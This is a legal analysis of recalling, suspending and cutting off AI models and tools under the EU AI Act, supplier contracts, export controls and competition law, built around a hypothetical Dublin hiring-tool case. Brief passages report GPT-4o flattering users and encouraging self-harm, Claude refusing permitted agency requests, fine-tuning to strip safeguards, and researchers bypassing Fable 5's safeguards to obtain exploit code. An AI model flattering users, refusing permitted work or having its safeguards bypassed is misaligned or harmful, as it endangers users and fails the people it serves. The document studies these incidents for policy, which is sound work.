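*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, then restored the previous version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model downloaded more than three million times a month from Hugging Face.

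According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), removing a model from hosting sites such as Hugging Face is a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, but determined ones can still find a copy stored or uploaded elsewhere. The report adds that developers can't guarantee that users will install an update, so a repair, like a recall, may not reach every copy.

If the provider of the hiring tool downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own servers, it can recall the tool as easily as before, because the employers still log in to those servers. The model's developer has no account to close, so it cannot cut off the provider's access that way, but an authority can still order the provider to stop. The recall becomes difficult if the provider has delivered the whole tool to the employers' servers, or if the fault is in the model and the Commission wants every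 copy out of use.

#### Ending the licence

Some open-weight licences contain termination clauses. Meta's licence for Llama 3.3, a language model released in December 2024, lets Meta terminate the licence if the user breaches any of its terms. The user must then delete the model and stop using it. Google's terms for Gemma 3, from 2025, give Google a similar right and also require the user to delete "Model Derivatives", which include modified versions of Gemma and other models trained on its output to behave like it.

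Both clauses depend on a breach by the user. If Meta discovered that Llama 3.3 itself was dangerous, it couldn't use section 6 of the licence to recall the model from users who had followed the rules. OpenAI has even less control over gpt-oss-120b, because it released the model under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that grants copyright permission irrevocably.

Enforcing a termination is also hard. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that developers can't monitor how people use downloaded models, detect patterns of abuse or trace misuse to its source. Meta would first have to find the user in breach, and then perhaps sue. Henderson and Lemley's doubts about whether copyright protects model weights matter more here than for a hosted model, because the developer can't cut off access itself and needs a court. A termination letter could still work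 against an established company that has lawyers and cares about its reputation.

#### Copies and modified versions

People also change the models they download. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned (further trained) thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that users can modify and redistribute a model without the original developer's knowledge. If somebody uploads an altered copy under a new name, a recall notice for the original may not mention it.

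The Act leaves a gap when someone modifies a general-purpose model. Article 93 lets the Commission send a request to the model's provider, but people who modify a model don't always become its provider. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 suggest, as a rough criterion, that they do if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Most fine-tuning uses far less. In those cases, the Commission could send its request to the original developer, which can't reach the altered copy, but not to the person who made the copy and could delete it. If that person has built the copy into an AI system, a market surveillance authority may be able to act against the system.

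#### What a recall can still do

Since the Act defines a recall by its aim, a provider without access can still carry one out in the legal sense. It could remove its download page, ask hosting sites to delist other copies, warn the companies it knows are using the system, and release a corrected version. These steps would probably satisfy a duty to take appropriate action, since the law can hardly require the provider to disable computers it doesn't control. But they wouldn't protect anyone from a user who wants to keep the faulty version.

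A recall may be somewhat more effective for the strongest models because of their size. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, running and fine-tuning the largest models requires resources and expertise, which concentrates the risk among well-resourced actors. Many ordinary businesses therefore use these models through hosting companies. If an authority persuaded a handful of those companies to stop hosting them, a large share of legitimate users would lose access, but well-resourced attackers would keep their copies.

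For these reasons, O'Brien and colleagues excluded open-source models from their proposals, calling the restrictions they discuss "largely unenforceable" for such models, and recommended that developers of the most capable models keep control of access. Later work puts more weight on precautions before release. Casper and colleagues discuss releasing a model in stages, so that its developer can watch how people use it while it can still withdraw the model. They also discuss leaving dangerous material out of the training data. Some studies found that this significantly reduced models' knowledge of biological threats, but one test on gpt-oss found it ineffective.

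### When a hospital or bank loses access overnight

O'Brien and colleagues warn that fully shutting down a dangerous model can break the applications built on it and, in some industries, lead to loss of life or significant economic harm. They predict these effects but don't measure them. In their two examples of actual shutdowns, Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta pulled its science model Galactica after three days, before many others had come to depend on them. They worry that companies will be more hesitant to shut down a model once it is part of thousands of products.

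Losing access to an AI system could harm people who depend on the organisations using it. If an emergency department relies on a model to summarise patients' records, its doctors must return to reading the full records while patients wait. A bank that loses its fraud screening must either let suspicious payments through or delay legitimate ones. A benefits office can go back to handling applications by hand, but people who need the money for rent may wait weeks longer.

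The statutory duty and the contractual right don't cover the same systems. Emergency triage and decisions on public benefits are high-risk uses under Annex III, but the entry on credit scoring expressly excludes systems for detecting financial fraud. A fault in the bank's fraud screening may therefore never trigger Article 20, but a dispute between the software company and its model supplier could stop the screening within hours.

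O'Brien and colleagues recommend that developers and customers in safety-critical fields agree in their contract on a fallback, such as an older model, ordinary software or human staff. Developers could also let emergency services keep access while cutting off others, but this won't always be safe. In one of their scenarios, the company decides against such exceptions because attackers could take over the permitted accounts. Human staff are a good fallback only if the organisation still employs enough people who still know how to do the work.

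The AI Act doesn't require a deployer to have an exit plan. Article 15 mentions backup plans, but only as one way for a provider to make a high-risk system robust. Under the NIS2 Directive, the EU's general cybersecurity law, hospitals and many public bodies must plan for business continuity and manage risks from their suppliers. The directive doesn't specify how long a supplier must keep serving them after a contract ends.

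#### Exit rules for financial firms

Banks, insurers and other financial firms have stricter rules under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2022/2554, which has applied since 17 January 2025. If an outside technology service supports a critical or important function, Article 28(8) requires the firm to have a documented and sufficiently tested exit plan. The firm must identify alternatives and be able to leave without disrupting its business or harming its clients. Article 30 requires the contract to include an adequate transition period, during which the supplier continues the service so that the firm can move to another supplier or bring the work in-house.

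These rules would probably cover a bank's fraud screening, because losing it could seriously disrupt payments. They probably wouldn't cover its hiring tool, since a bank can manage without one for a few months.

The transition period binds only the company that agrees to it. If a bank buys fraud screening from a software company that rents its model from OpenAI, the software company might promise six months of continued service. OpenAI hasn't made that promise, so it can still suspend the software company overnight. The bank might then be able to claim damages, but it would still lose its fraud screening. A second model that the software company has already tested would protect the bank far better than the promise.

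A transition clause doesn't override an order under the AI Act either. If an authority orders a provider to recall a faulty credit-scoring system, the provider has at most 15 working days to comply under Article 79. A bank that needs three months to replace the system would have to assess loan applications by hand for most of that time.

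## Who can compel a cutoff, and who can prevent one?

Many people and organisations can ask an authority to act against an AI system, but hardly any can force the authority to act. The AI Act lets the authority decide, while a supplier's contract lets the supplier decide whether to cut off access. Governments can also use other laws, such as export controls. In June 2026, an export control order took a leading model offline worldwide on the day it arrived.

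### Asking an authority to act

Article 85 of the AI Act lets any person or company with grounds to consider that someone has broken the Act complain to a market surveillance authority. The complainant doesn't have to be a victim, so the rejected applicant, her trade union or a competitor could all complain about the hiring tool. The authority must take the complaint into account and handle it under the authority's own procedures, but Article 85 sets no deadline and doesn't entitle anyone to a decision or a recall.

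The applicant has a stronger position under data protection law. If she complains to the data protection authority that a company misused her personal data, and the authority doesn't handle the complaint or tells her nothing for three months, Article 78 of the General Data Protection Regulation lets her take the authority to court. The AI Act has no equivalent, so she would depend on whatever remedies national law provides against an inactive authority.

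A national authority has more influence when the AI Office supervises the system, for example because the model supplier has bought the hiring tool's provider. Under Article 75(2a), as printed by artificialintelligenceact.eu, the authority can ask the Office to assess the case if it has "well-founded and sufficient reasons" to suspect a breach. The authority must name the company, describe the facts and identify the rules at issue. The Office must take "utmost account" of the request and say within four months whether it intends to use its powers, giving reasons if it does not.

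The authority must send this request through its country's single contact point, but only five countries had notified the Commission of theirs by the summer of 2026. Article 75a(2) also lets an authority write to the Office when it only has "reason to suspect" a breach, but sets no deadline for that request. An authority with thirty complaints and no test results of its own might have to start with this second kind of request.

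Article 77 lets national bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, obtain documents about a system from the market surveillance authority, which must request them from the provider or deployer where necessary. If the documents don't show whether someone has breached fundamental-rights law, the body can request a technical test of a high-risk system under Article 77(3), which the Omnibus left unchanged. The authority must then organise the test within a reasonable time. From December 2027, an equality body could force a test of the hiring tool this way. It couldn't make the authority order a recall afterwards, but it could use the results under its own powers, for instance to support a discrimination claim.

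For general-purpose models, the request goes to the Commission. Article 89(2) lets a downstream provider, such as the hiring tool's provider, complain about the company whose model it uses. Under Article 90, the scientific panel, a group of independent experts, can send the Commission a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete and identifiable risk at Union level or meets the conditions for classification as having systemic risk. The Commission may then use its powers to assess the matter. Ignoring a well-argued alert would embarrass the Commission, but Article 90 doesn't oblige it to act.

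| Who asks | Provision | What the recipient must do | Right to an order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any person or company | Article 85 | Take the complaint into account | No |
| National authority, about a system under the AI Office | Article 75(2a) | Reply within four months, with reasons for any refusal | No |
| Fundamental-rights body | Article 77 | Supply documents and, if these are insufficient, organise a test of a high-risk system | No |
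| Downstream provider, about a model | Article 89(2) | Receive a reasoned complaint; no deadline | No |
| Scientific panel, about a model | Article 90 | Nothing specific; the Commission may assess the matter | No |
| Designated consumer organisation | Directive (EU) 2020/1828 | A court must decide the claim | Yes, if it proves its case |

### Consumer organisations in court

Under Directive (EU) 2020/1828, organisations designated by a member state can sue companies on behalf of consumers. Article 110 of the AI Act, which under the Omnibus has applied since 27 July 2026, adds the Act to the list of laws they can enforce this way. A court can order a company to stop a practice, provisionally in urgent cases. The organisation has to show an infringement that harms or may harm consumers' collective interests, but doesn't have to prove that any individual suffered a loss or that the company was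 at fault.

A designated organisation could use this route on 5 December 2026 against a companion app that manipulates lonely users into ruinous spending, if the manipulation met the conditions of the Article 5 ban. The organisation wouldn't first have to persuade a market surveillance authority to investigate. If the court agreed, it could order the provider to stop offering the app in that form, and the provider would face penalties for disobeying.

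The directive is a poor basis for a claim about the hiring tool. It defines consumers as people acting outside their trade or profession, and a job applicant is probably not acting as a consumer towards the employer or its software company. Equality law is a more natural basis. A lawsuit over a general-purpose model would raise another problem, because Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive powers to enforce the Act's chapter on these models. The supplier would argue that a national court therefore can't enforce the same duties when a consumer organisation sues. The organisation could reply that lawmakers added the whole Act to the directive without excluding that chapter. The Court of Justice would probably have to settle the point.

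### Undoing an order

A company that receives an order can challenge it in a national court, or in the EU courts if the order comes from the AI Office or the Commission. Other member states and the Commission can also get a national measure overturned through the procedure in the European Commission's *Article 81*, which follows the three-month objection period in Article 79.

If another country's authority objects in time, or the Commission considers the measure contrary to EU law, the Commission consults the authority and the companies concerned. It must decide within six months of the original notification, or 60 days for a banned practice. If it finds the measure unjustified, the member state must withdraw it. In the earlier example, the other authorities received notice of the Irish recall on 27 March 2028, so the decision would be due by about 27 September. Article 81 doesn't suspend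 the measure in the meantime, so Irish employers could be without the tool for half a year even if the Commission later finds the recall unjustified.

The tool provider has a right to be consulted in this procedure but can't start it. It could ask a sympathetic authority to object, but this carries some risk, because if the Commission finds the measure justified, every member state must take appropriate restrictive measures against the tool. Article 81 also applies only once an authority has taken a measure. If the Irish authority decides to do nothing, the Polish authority can't use Article 81 to make it act, though the Polish authority may investigate the tool on the Polish market.

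### When the supplier does nothing

Only the supplier can use the suspension clause in its contract. If it chooses not to, neither the applicants nor the employers can enforce its usage policy.

An employer can stop using the tool and cancel its subscription, subject to its contract with the tool provider. That protects its own applicants, but the other thirty-nine employers keep using the tool. A rejected applicant can sue the employer for discrimination and may win compensation. Depending on national law, the court might also order the employer to change how it selects applicants, but a judgment against one employer wouldn't close the tool provider's account.

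The EU's new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, will give people who suffer physical harm another possible defendant. It covers software and AI in products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A supplier can be liable if its model is a component of a product, such as a toy, and a fault in the model injures someone. The directive doesn't provide compensation for discrimination alone or require a cutoff, but the prospect of injury claims gives suppliers a financial reason to act against dangerous customers.

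No provision of the AI Act lets an authority make a supplier invoke its own terms. The authority can order the tool provider to fix or recall the tool, and if the fault lies in the model, the Commission can ask the supplier to restrict the model. When neither step is possible yet, publicity may be an outsider's best option. OpenAI suspended the toy maker FoloToy within days of a critical report by a consumer organisation that had no contract with either company.

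### Why Fable 5 went offline

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, disabled it for every customer on 12 June, and restored access on 1 July. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) and *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explain who made each decision.

The US government issued an export-control directive requiring Anthropic to suspend all access by foreign nationals to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards. The directive also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic employees, so blocking foreign internet addresses wouldn't have been enough. It took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so the company turned both models off for everyone, including American citizens, whose access the directive didn't forbid.

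The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic later said that the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had got around Fable 5's safeguards. They had prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. In Anthropic's tests, less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could write the same demonstration.

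If those tests were sound, the government had reacted to a capability already widely available. However, Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, and its account doesn't include the government's reasoning. Anthropic complied but objected that a narrow bypass shouldn't lead to the recall of a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. It said governments should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a transparent and fair statutory process based on technical facts.

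The company then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The government approved Mythos 5 for a limited set of American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed that the controls had been relaxed, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic also announced commitments to the government, including expanded early access to new models and a large amount of computing power for government testing and research. The directive therefore gave the government influence over more than the original fault.

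A European company that had built a hiring tool on Fable 5 would have lost access to the model without any European authority deciding anything. It would have had no right to a hearing under the AI Act, because the US government issued the order to Anthropic.

### Sanctions and export controls

Export controls restrict which technology a company may supply to which countries or people. Sanctions forbid or limit dealings with named people or companies, or with whole territories. Either can oblige a supplier to stop serving a customer mid-contract, even if the customer has followed the usage policy.

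American export law can treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's country. This "deemed export" rule helps explain why an export directive could apply to people in California. Export law applies less obviously to hosted software, since the customer never receives a copy of the model. The Commerce Department advised in 2009 that providing computing capacity over the internet was not in itself an export. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the American law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the Fable directive an escalation in the use of export controls. It advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls to assess the nationality of AI users.

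American sanctions generally bar a company in the United States from providing services without a licence to a person whose assets the Treasury has blocked, or to a company at least 50% owned by blocked persons. If a blocked person bought half of the hiring tool's provider, an American model supplier would have to suspend the provider's account. It could be penalised for continuing service during a thirty-day notice period, even if the contract promised one.

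Suppliers sometimes go further than their customers think the law requires. In July 2025, the EU sanctioned Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft. Microsoft suspended Nayara's email and other services within days. Nayara went to the Delhi High Court, arguing that neither American nor Indian law required the suspension, and Microsoft restored the services before the court ruled on the merits. A global supplier has reason to be cautious, because it may answer to several governments and a penalty could cost it far more than one customer's fees.

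EU law can also forbid a supplier to obey a foreign sanction. The Blocking Statute, Regulation (EC) No 2271/96, prohibits companies incorporated in the Union from complying with certain American sanctions, mainly on Cuba and Iran. In *Bank Melli Iran v Telekom Deutschland* (2021), the German branch of an Iranian bank challenged Telekom's termination of its telephone and internet contracts. The Court of Justice held that a company must prove it had another reason for ending a contract if the evidence suggests on its face that it was complying with those sanctions. If it cannot, a national court can annul the termination unless that would burden the company disproportionately. The same rule could bind OpenAI's Irish subsidiary, but it would not have helped anyone keep access to Fable 5, because the statute covers only the foreign laws it lists.

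### A government as the customer

The US government has also used its position as a customer to press Anthropic to loosen its terms. The government had been using Claude in defence and intelligence work since 2024 under terms that banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the autumn of 2025, the Department of Defense, now also called the Department of War, demanded the right to put Claude to "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two bans.

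According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days from 24 February 2026 to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. Otherwise, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act, which can compel companies to supply what national defence needs. The designation would have ended the government's use of Claude, while use of the Act would have forced Anthropic to keep supplying it without the restrictions.

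Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its technology. Agencies that were using its products, such as the Department of War, had six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic. The formal designation followed a few days later. The Treasury and other agencies removed or blocked Claude, so in this case the customer cut off access.

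The Pentagon argued that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during military operations. According to evidence the government did not rebut, Anthropic couldn't access, change or shut down the models it had delivered to the Pentagon's systems, and it couldn't see the Pentagon's prompts. Its usage policy limited the Pentagon only by contract. Anthropic had far less power over the Pentagon than a model supplier has over the hiring tool's provider, because all of that provider's requests pass through the supplier's or its cloud partner's computers.

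#### Two courts, two statutes

Anthropic challenged the measures in two courts because the department had relied on two different supply-chain laws. In California, Judge Lin provisionally blocked the broader ban in March and ruled largely for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, had denied it a hearing beforehand, and had broken one of the two laws, 10 U.S.C. § 3252. That law concerns the risk that an "adversary" sabotages or subverts a national security system. It gave Hegseth no authority to make contractors end all business with Anthropic. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

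The federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on 25 September under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, ruling two to one that the department could exclude Claude from its own supply chain. The majority said the question depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The judges thought it reasonable to fear that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks that the department considered necessary and permitted under the contract.

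The rulings conflict less than they appear to. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the appeals court didn't dispute Judge Lin's view that the first law requires a bad motive, but held that the second law doesn't. The dissenting judge thought that both laws do.

The courts also focused on different forms of control. A company that can't shut down a delivered model can still train the next one to refuse certain tasks. The majority relied partly on an incident in which Claude refused requests from an agency's researchers. The California court treated that incident as minor because the agency was using the ordinary commercial version and Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem.

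In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider. The government replied on 18 November that the case raised no legal questions of broad significance, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

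Even if Anthropic wins on every point, the department won't have to use Claude. Judge Lin noted that the department is free to choose its AI supplier. Her ruling limits how far a government may go in punishing a supplier and in making other customers drop it.

### Stopping a contractual cutoff

A customer that wants to keep its access needs a court or authority with power over the supplier. The AI Act does not let a market surveillance authority order a model supplier to keep serving the hiring tool's provider.

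The usual remedy is an injunction that preserves access until an arbitrator decides the dispute. Irish courts generally ask whether the customer has a serious case, whether money could later compensate the customer, and where the balance of justice lies. They normally require a stronger case before ordering a company to take a step such as reconnecting an account.

OpenAI's limits on liability could help the customer on the second point. In *AB v CD* (2014), the owner of an online marketplace tried to end a licensee's contract, which excluded claims for lost profits and capped damages. The English Court of Appeal held that such limits can make damages an inadequate remedy, and it granted an injunction pending arbitration. An Irish court wouldn't have to follow that decision, but a tool provider that stands to lose $120,000 and could recover at most $60,000 would have a good argument for a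 similar injunction.

The supplier would argue that a court shouldn't make it serve a customer it believes is harming applicants. To get an injunction, the customer would normally have to promise to compensate the supplier if the injunction later proved unjustified, which a small company may not be able to afford. If the contract plainly permits the cutoff, as Cursor's change-of-control clause apparently did, the court may have no breach to restrain.

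#### Refusal to supply

Competition law can protect a customer even when the contract doesn't. Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids companies from abusing a dominant position, and refusing to supply a customer can be an abuse. In *Commercial Solvents* (1974), the Court of Justice held that a dominant producer of a chemical had abused its position by cutting off a drug maker because it wanted to make the drug itself. A dominant model supplier would risk the same accusation if it cut off the hiring tool's provider just before launching its own hiring tool.

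The customer must first prove dominance, which is difficult while several companies sell comparable models. In *Bronner* (1998), the Court also set a demanding test for access to a company's own infrastructure. The refusal must be likely to eliminate all competition from the customer, the input must be indispensable, and the company must have no objective justification. If the tool provider could switch to another model within a month, the first supplier's model would hardly be indispensable.

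The Court relaxed this test in February 2025 in a case about Android Auto, Google's software for using phone apps in cars. Google had refused to make the platform work with an app for finding charging stations. The Court held that the platform didn't have to be indispensable, because Google had developed it for other companies' apps to use. Model suppliers also build their APIs for other companies, so a customer could try the same argument. A dominant supplier could still refuse if access would endanger the platform's security or integrity, and many cutoffs for misuse would probably meet that condition.

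Competition authorities can act before they finish a case. In December 2025, while it was still investigating Meta, Italy's competition authority ordered the company to suspend new WhatsApp business terms that shut out rival AI chatbots. AI companies were the customers in that dispute, but an authority could use the same power against a dominant AI supplier if waiting would cause serious and irreparable damage to competition. Some national laws don't require dominance. German law, for example, protects a business that depends on a particular supplier and has no reasonable way to switch, which may help a small company whose product works with only one model.

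## How do the statute and the contract work together on the same fault?

Suppose that in January 2028 an employer in Dublin finds that its hiring tool rejects applicants with career breaks, most of them women. The tool's provider is a small company with forty customers, and the tool runs on another company's hosted model. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) notes that the high-risk rules cover a tool already in service on 2 December 2027 only if its design changes significantly after that date. So assume that the provider rebuilt the scoring in mid-December. If it had left the tool unchanged, probably neither company would have a duty under the Act to stop it, and the outcome would depend on the contracts and equality law.

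### The case under the AI Act

On Monday 10 January, an analyst at the employer finds that the tool recommended interviews for 45 of 150 applicants without a career break (30%) but only 3 of 50 with one (6%). She removes the career break from 20 rejected CVs and runs them again, and the tool now recommends 17. The employer has reason to consider that ordinary use endangers applicants' rights, so under Article 26(5) it must suspend the tool and inform the provider and the market surveillance authority. Ireland has 15 such authorities, according to William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), so the analyst may have to find out which one to inform.

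If the results also breach equality law, they count as a serious incident. The provider must then report it by 25 January, because the 15-day reporting period can start when the employer becomes aware of the incident.

On 11 January the provider repeats the test with 500 CVs and gets the same result. Article 20 requires it to act immediately. On 12 January, two days after the discovery, it disables the tool for all forty employers and tells them why. It traces the bias to its own instruction, which told the model to reward an "unbroken record". It rewrites the instruction, repeats its tests and restores the tool on 9 February.

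A less willing provider might reply that 200 applicants at one employer prove nothing, and leave the tool on. The authority then has to evaluate the tool under Article 79. If that takes five weeks, which would be fast, the authority can announce an order on 15 February, issue it on 1 March, and recall the tool from the Irish market on 23 March, 73 days after the discovery. If each of the other thirty-nine employers ranks 20 applicants every working day, the tool will have ranked about 40,000 more people by then. Those employers might not know about the problem, because the Dublin employer doesn't have to warn the provider's other customers.

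### The same case under the supplier's terms

Now assume that the model supplier uses the terms in OpenAI's May 2025 business agreement, and that the tool provider keeps its tool running while it investigates. On 10 January the supplier probably doesn't know about the fault, because the employer has no contract with it and Article 26(5) doesn't require the employer to inform it.

The supplier may first hear of the fault from the tool provider. On 13 January the provider asks for access to an older version of the model to check whether it is the source of the bias. This request is risky for the provider because it gives the supplier evidence that the tool may be breaking the law. The agreement forbids breaking the law and lets the supplier suspend access for any violation.

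On Friday 14 January the supplier suspends the account. All forty employers lose the tool within minutes, almost ten weeks before the authority could have recalled it from an unwilling provider. On Monday the provider opens an account with a competing supplier, and by Thursday 20 January the tool is back online. The instruction to reward an unbroken record is in the provider's software, so the new model follows it too and the same people fail. The first supplier no longer contributes to the discrimination, but the discrimination continues, and the supplier's terms don't oblige it to warn the new supplier or the authority.

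Under the Act, the tool is non-compliant whichever model it uses, so the provider has to correct it before employers use it again. The provider may also need a new conformity assessment if the change of model is a substantial modification. In June 2026 the AI Office was still drafting guidelines on what counts as one, according to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026).

A suspension can even make it harder to comply with the Act. If the fault creates a risk, Article 20(2) requires the provider to investigate the causes, but it can't test a model it can no longer access. If the bias did come from the first supplier's model, switching models might fix the tool without anyone learning why, while other companies' hiring tools kept using the biased model.

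| Step | What stops | What keeps running | Who bears the immediate loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer suspends use, 10 January | Ranking at one employer | The tool at thirty-nine others | That employer, which screens CVs by hand |
| Provider disables the tool, 12 January | The tool at all forty employers | The provider's other products | Provider and employers, as their contracts divide it |
| Supplier suspends the account, 14 January | Every product on the account | The model for other customers, and the tool once it moves | Mainly the tool provider |
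| Authority recalls the tool, 23 March | The tool in Ireland | Sales outside the Union | Provider and employers, as their contracts divide it |

The rejected applicants bear a loss in all four cases. If one wins a discrimination claim against the employer, the employer may try to recover the compensation from the tool provider.

### If the model supplier also made the tool

If the same company had developed both the model and the tool, the AI Office would supervise it under Article 75(1) in place of the Irish authority. The Dublin employer isn't part of the company's group, so under recital 31 of the European Union's Omnibus it would still answer to the Irish authority for how it uses the tool. Article 26(5) requires the employer to inform "the relevant market surveillance authority" but doesn't specify which one that is when supervision is split, so informing both would be safest.

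The Irish authority can still ask the Office to act. If it does on 17 January, the Office has until 17 May to say whether it will, which is almost two months after the earliest recall in the first version of the case. The Office could move faster. If the Office takes the case, under recital 34 it must keep the national contact point informed of major steps, such as a fine or a recall. According to The Brussels Times (2026), there is a dedicated complaint tool for systems that the Office supervises, so applicants don't have to go through the Irish authority.

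When the same company provides the tool and its model, contract offers little way to stop the tool. No separate supplier can cut off access to the model, and the company is unlikely to suspend its own product for violating its own usage policy. It can end an employer's subscription, but that leaves the fault in the tool. Stopping the tool for everyone depends on the company's duty under Article 20 and on the Office.

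### Terms the Act relies on

Article 20 obliges the provider to disable a faulty system where that is appropriate, but it doesn't give the provider access to its customers' computers. If the provider hosts the tool, it can close logins. If employers have installed the tool on their own servers, the provider needs software that it can disable remotely, or a promise from each employer to stop using the tool when told to. The provider also needs a contractual right to disable the tool immediately, since an employer could otherwise claim that switching off a paid service was a breach.

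Article 25(4) requires the tool provider and its model supplier to agree in writing on the help the provider needs to comply with the Act. The amended paragraph, as Osborne Clarke prints it, names suppliers of AI models. It exempts suppliers who offer components to the public under a free and open-source licence, unless the component is a general-purpose model. The developer of a free general-purpose model that thousands of companies download may therefore need written terms with each company that builds a high-risk system on it. Attaching a standard document to the download is probably the only practical way to do that.

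The paragraph doesn't list what the agreement must contain. In the Dublin case, the provider would want access to older model versions, records of its requests, and warning before the supplier retires a model. Most of all, it would want to run tests during a suspension. A supplier could fairly refuse to keep serving live applicants through an account it considers abusive, but it risks little by letting the provider run tests with invented CVs.

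Article 25(4) doesn't require the supplier to keep serving the provider for any period. The closest rule is Article 17, which requires a high-risk provider's quality management system to cover "security-of-supply related measures". A tool provider that depends on one model and has no plan for losing it would struggle to show compliance. A second model, tested and documented in advance, would be good evidence of compliance.

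The AI Office may also publish voluntary model terms for these contracts. Oddly, the sentence that allows this mentions suppliers of tools, services, components and processes, but not suppliers of AI models.

### The EU model clauses for public buyers

The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) are a template schedule that a public body, such as a city or a hospital, can attach to its contract with an AI supplier. Inside Privacy's *EU's Community of Practice Publishes Updated AI Model Contractual Clauses* describes them as non-binding and notes a second version for systems that are not high-risk. Private companies can use them too, according to Cooley's *Model Contractual Clauses for AI Procurement in the EU*, so the Dublin employer could have proposed them to the tool provider.

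The corrective action clause closely follows Article 20. A supplier that considers, or has reason to consider, that its system does not conform to the clauses must immediately bring it into conformity and inform the buyer. But the clause leaves out withdrawal, disabling and recall. The supplier still has those duties under the Act, though a buyer that wants a contractual right to have the system switched off has to add one to the contract.

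Buyers can at least stop the system themselves, because the supplier must build in a "stop" button or similar procedure before delivery that halts it in a safe state. If one city stops its system, that protects the city's own applicants but doesn't affect other buyers.

The clauses mention suspension by the supplier in only one situation, a disagreement over audit fees, when the supplier may not suspend its obligations. A buyer may audit the supplier once a year, or after a substantial modification, and pays a reasonable fee for the supplier's costs unless the audit finds a breach. The schedule doesn't specify whether the supplier may suspend the service for another reason, such as misuse by the buyer's staff.

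The schedule contains no termination clause either. If an audit reveals defects, the buyer sets a reasonable period for repairing them, and a supplier that misses the deadline is automatically in default. Whether the buyer can then end the contract depends on the rest of the agreement and on national law. A city that attached the schedule to a contract with no termination clause could therefore clearly establish default but might have to argue about what remedies it has.

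When the contract ends, the clauses require the supplier to hand over the system's logs without delay. An optional provision also requires the supplier to give the buyer enough information to manage the system's risks alone if the buyer keeps using it. This makes sense for software on the city's own servers. If the system depends on a hosted model, the city would have the logs but no working system.

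### How a contract can move a duty

A contract can affect who counts as the provider, or at least who carries out the provider's obligations. Article 25(1) makes a company the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, but this is "without prejudice to contractual arrangements stipulating that the obligations are otherwise allocated". A reseller that puts its own brand on the hiring tool could therefore contract for the original provider to handle recalls.

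It is uncertain whether such an agreement binds an authority. The phrase could mean that the original provider keeps the statutory duties, or only that it must compensate the reseller if it neglects them. A cautious reseller would make sure it can disable the tool on its own. CERRE reports that the AI Office is also preparing guidelines on responsibilities along the supply chain, which could help settle the question.

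#### When the policy forbids high-risk use

A supplier's usage policy can have a stronger effect: it can help make the customer a provider under the statute. Suppose the Dublin employer had set up a general chatbot to rank CVs instead of buying a hiring tool, even though the chatbot's terms forbid employment decisions. The employer would have changed the chatbot's purpose, so under Article 25(1)(c) it would become the provider of a high-risk system and would need technical documentation, a conformity assessment and a monitoring plan.

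Normally the chatbot's developer would have to help, for example with documentation and technical access for testing. But Article 25(2) releases it from this duty if it "has clearly specified" that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. The ban therefore leaves the employer with all the duties of a provider but without the information it needs to fulfil them. Breaking the ban is also a ground for closing the employer's account, so in practice the employer has to stop the high-risk use.

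The exception is badly drafted. It begins "This paragraph shall not apply", but the same paragraph also contains the rule that the original provider stops being the provider. On a literal reading, a developer that forbids high-risk use would remain the provider of the employer's system, which can hardly be the intention. The exception probably covers only the duty to cooperate and hand over documentation, because the rest of the sentence mentions only that duty.

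It is also not obvious how clear a ban must be. One line in a long usage policy might not be clear enough, particularly if an employer could easily miss it. If the developer's sales pages show the chatbot ranking CVs, the ban probably won't help the developer, which would then have a provider's duties from the start.

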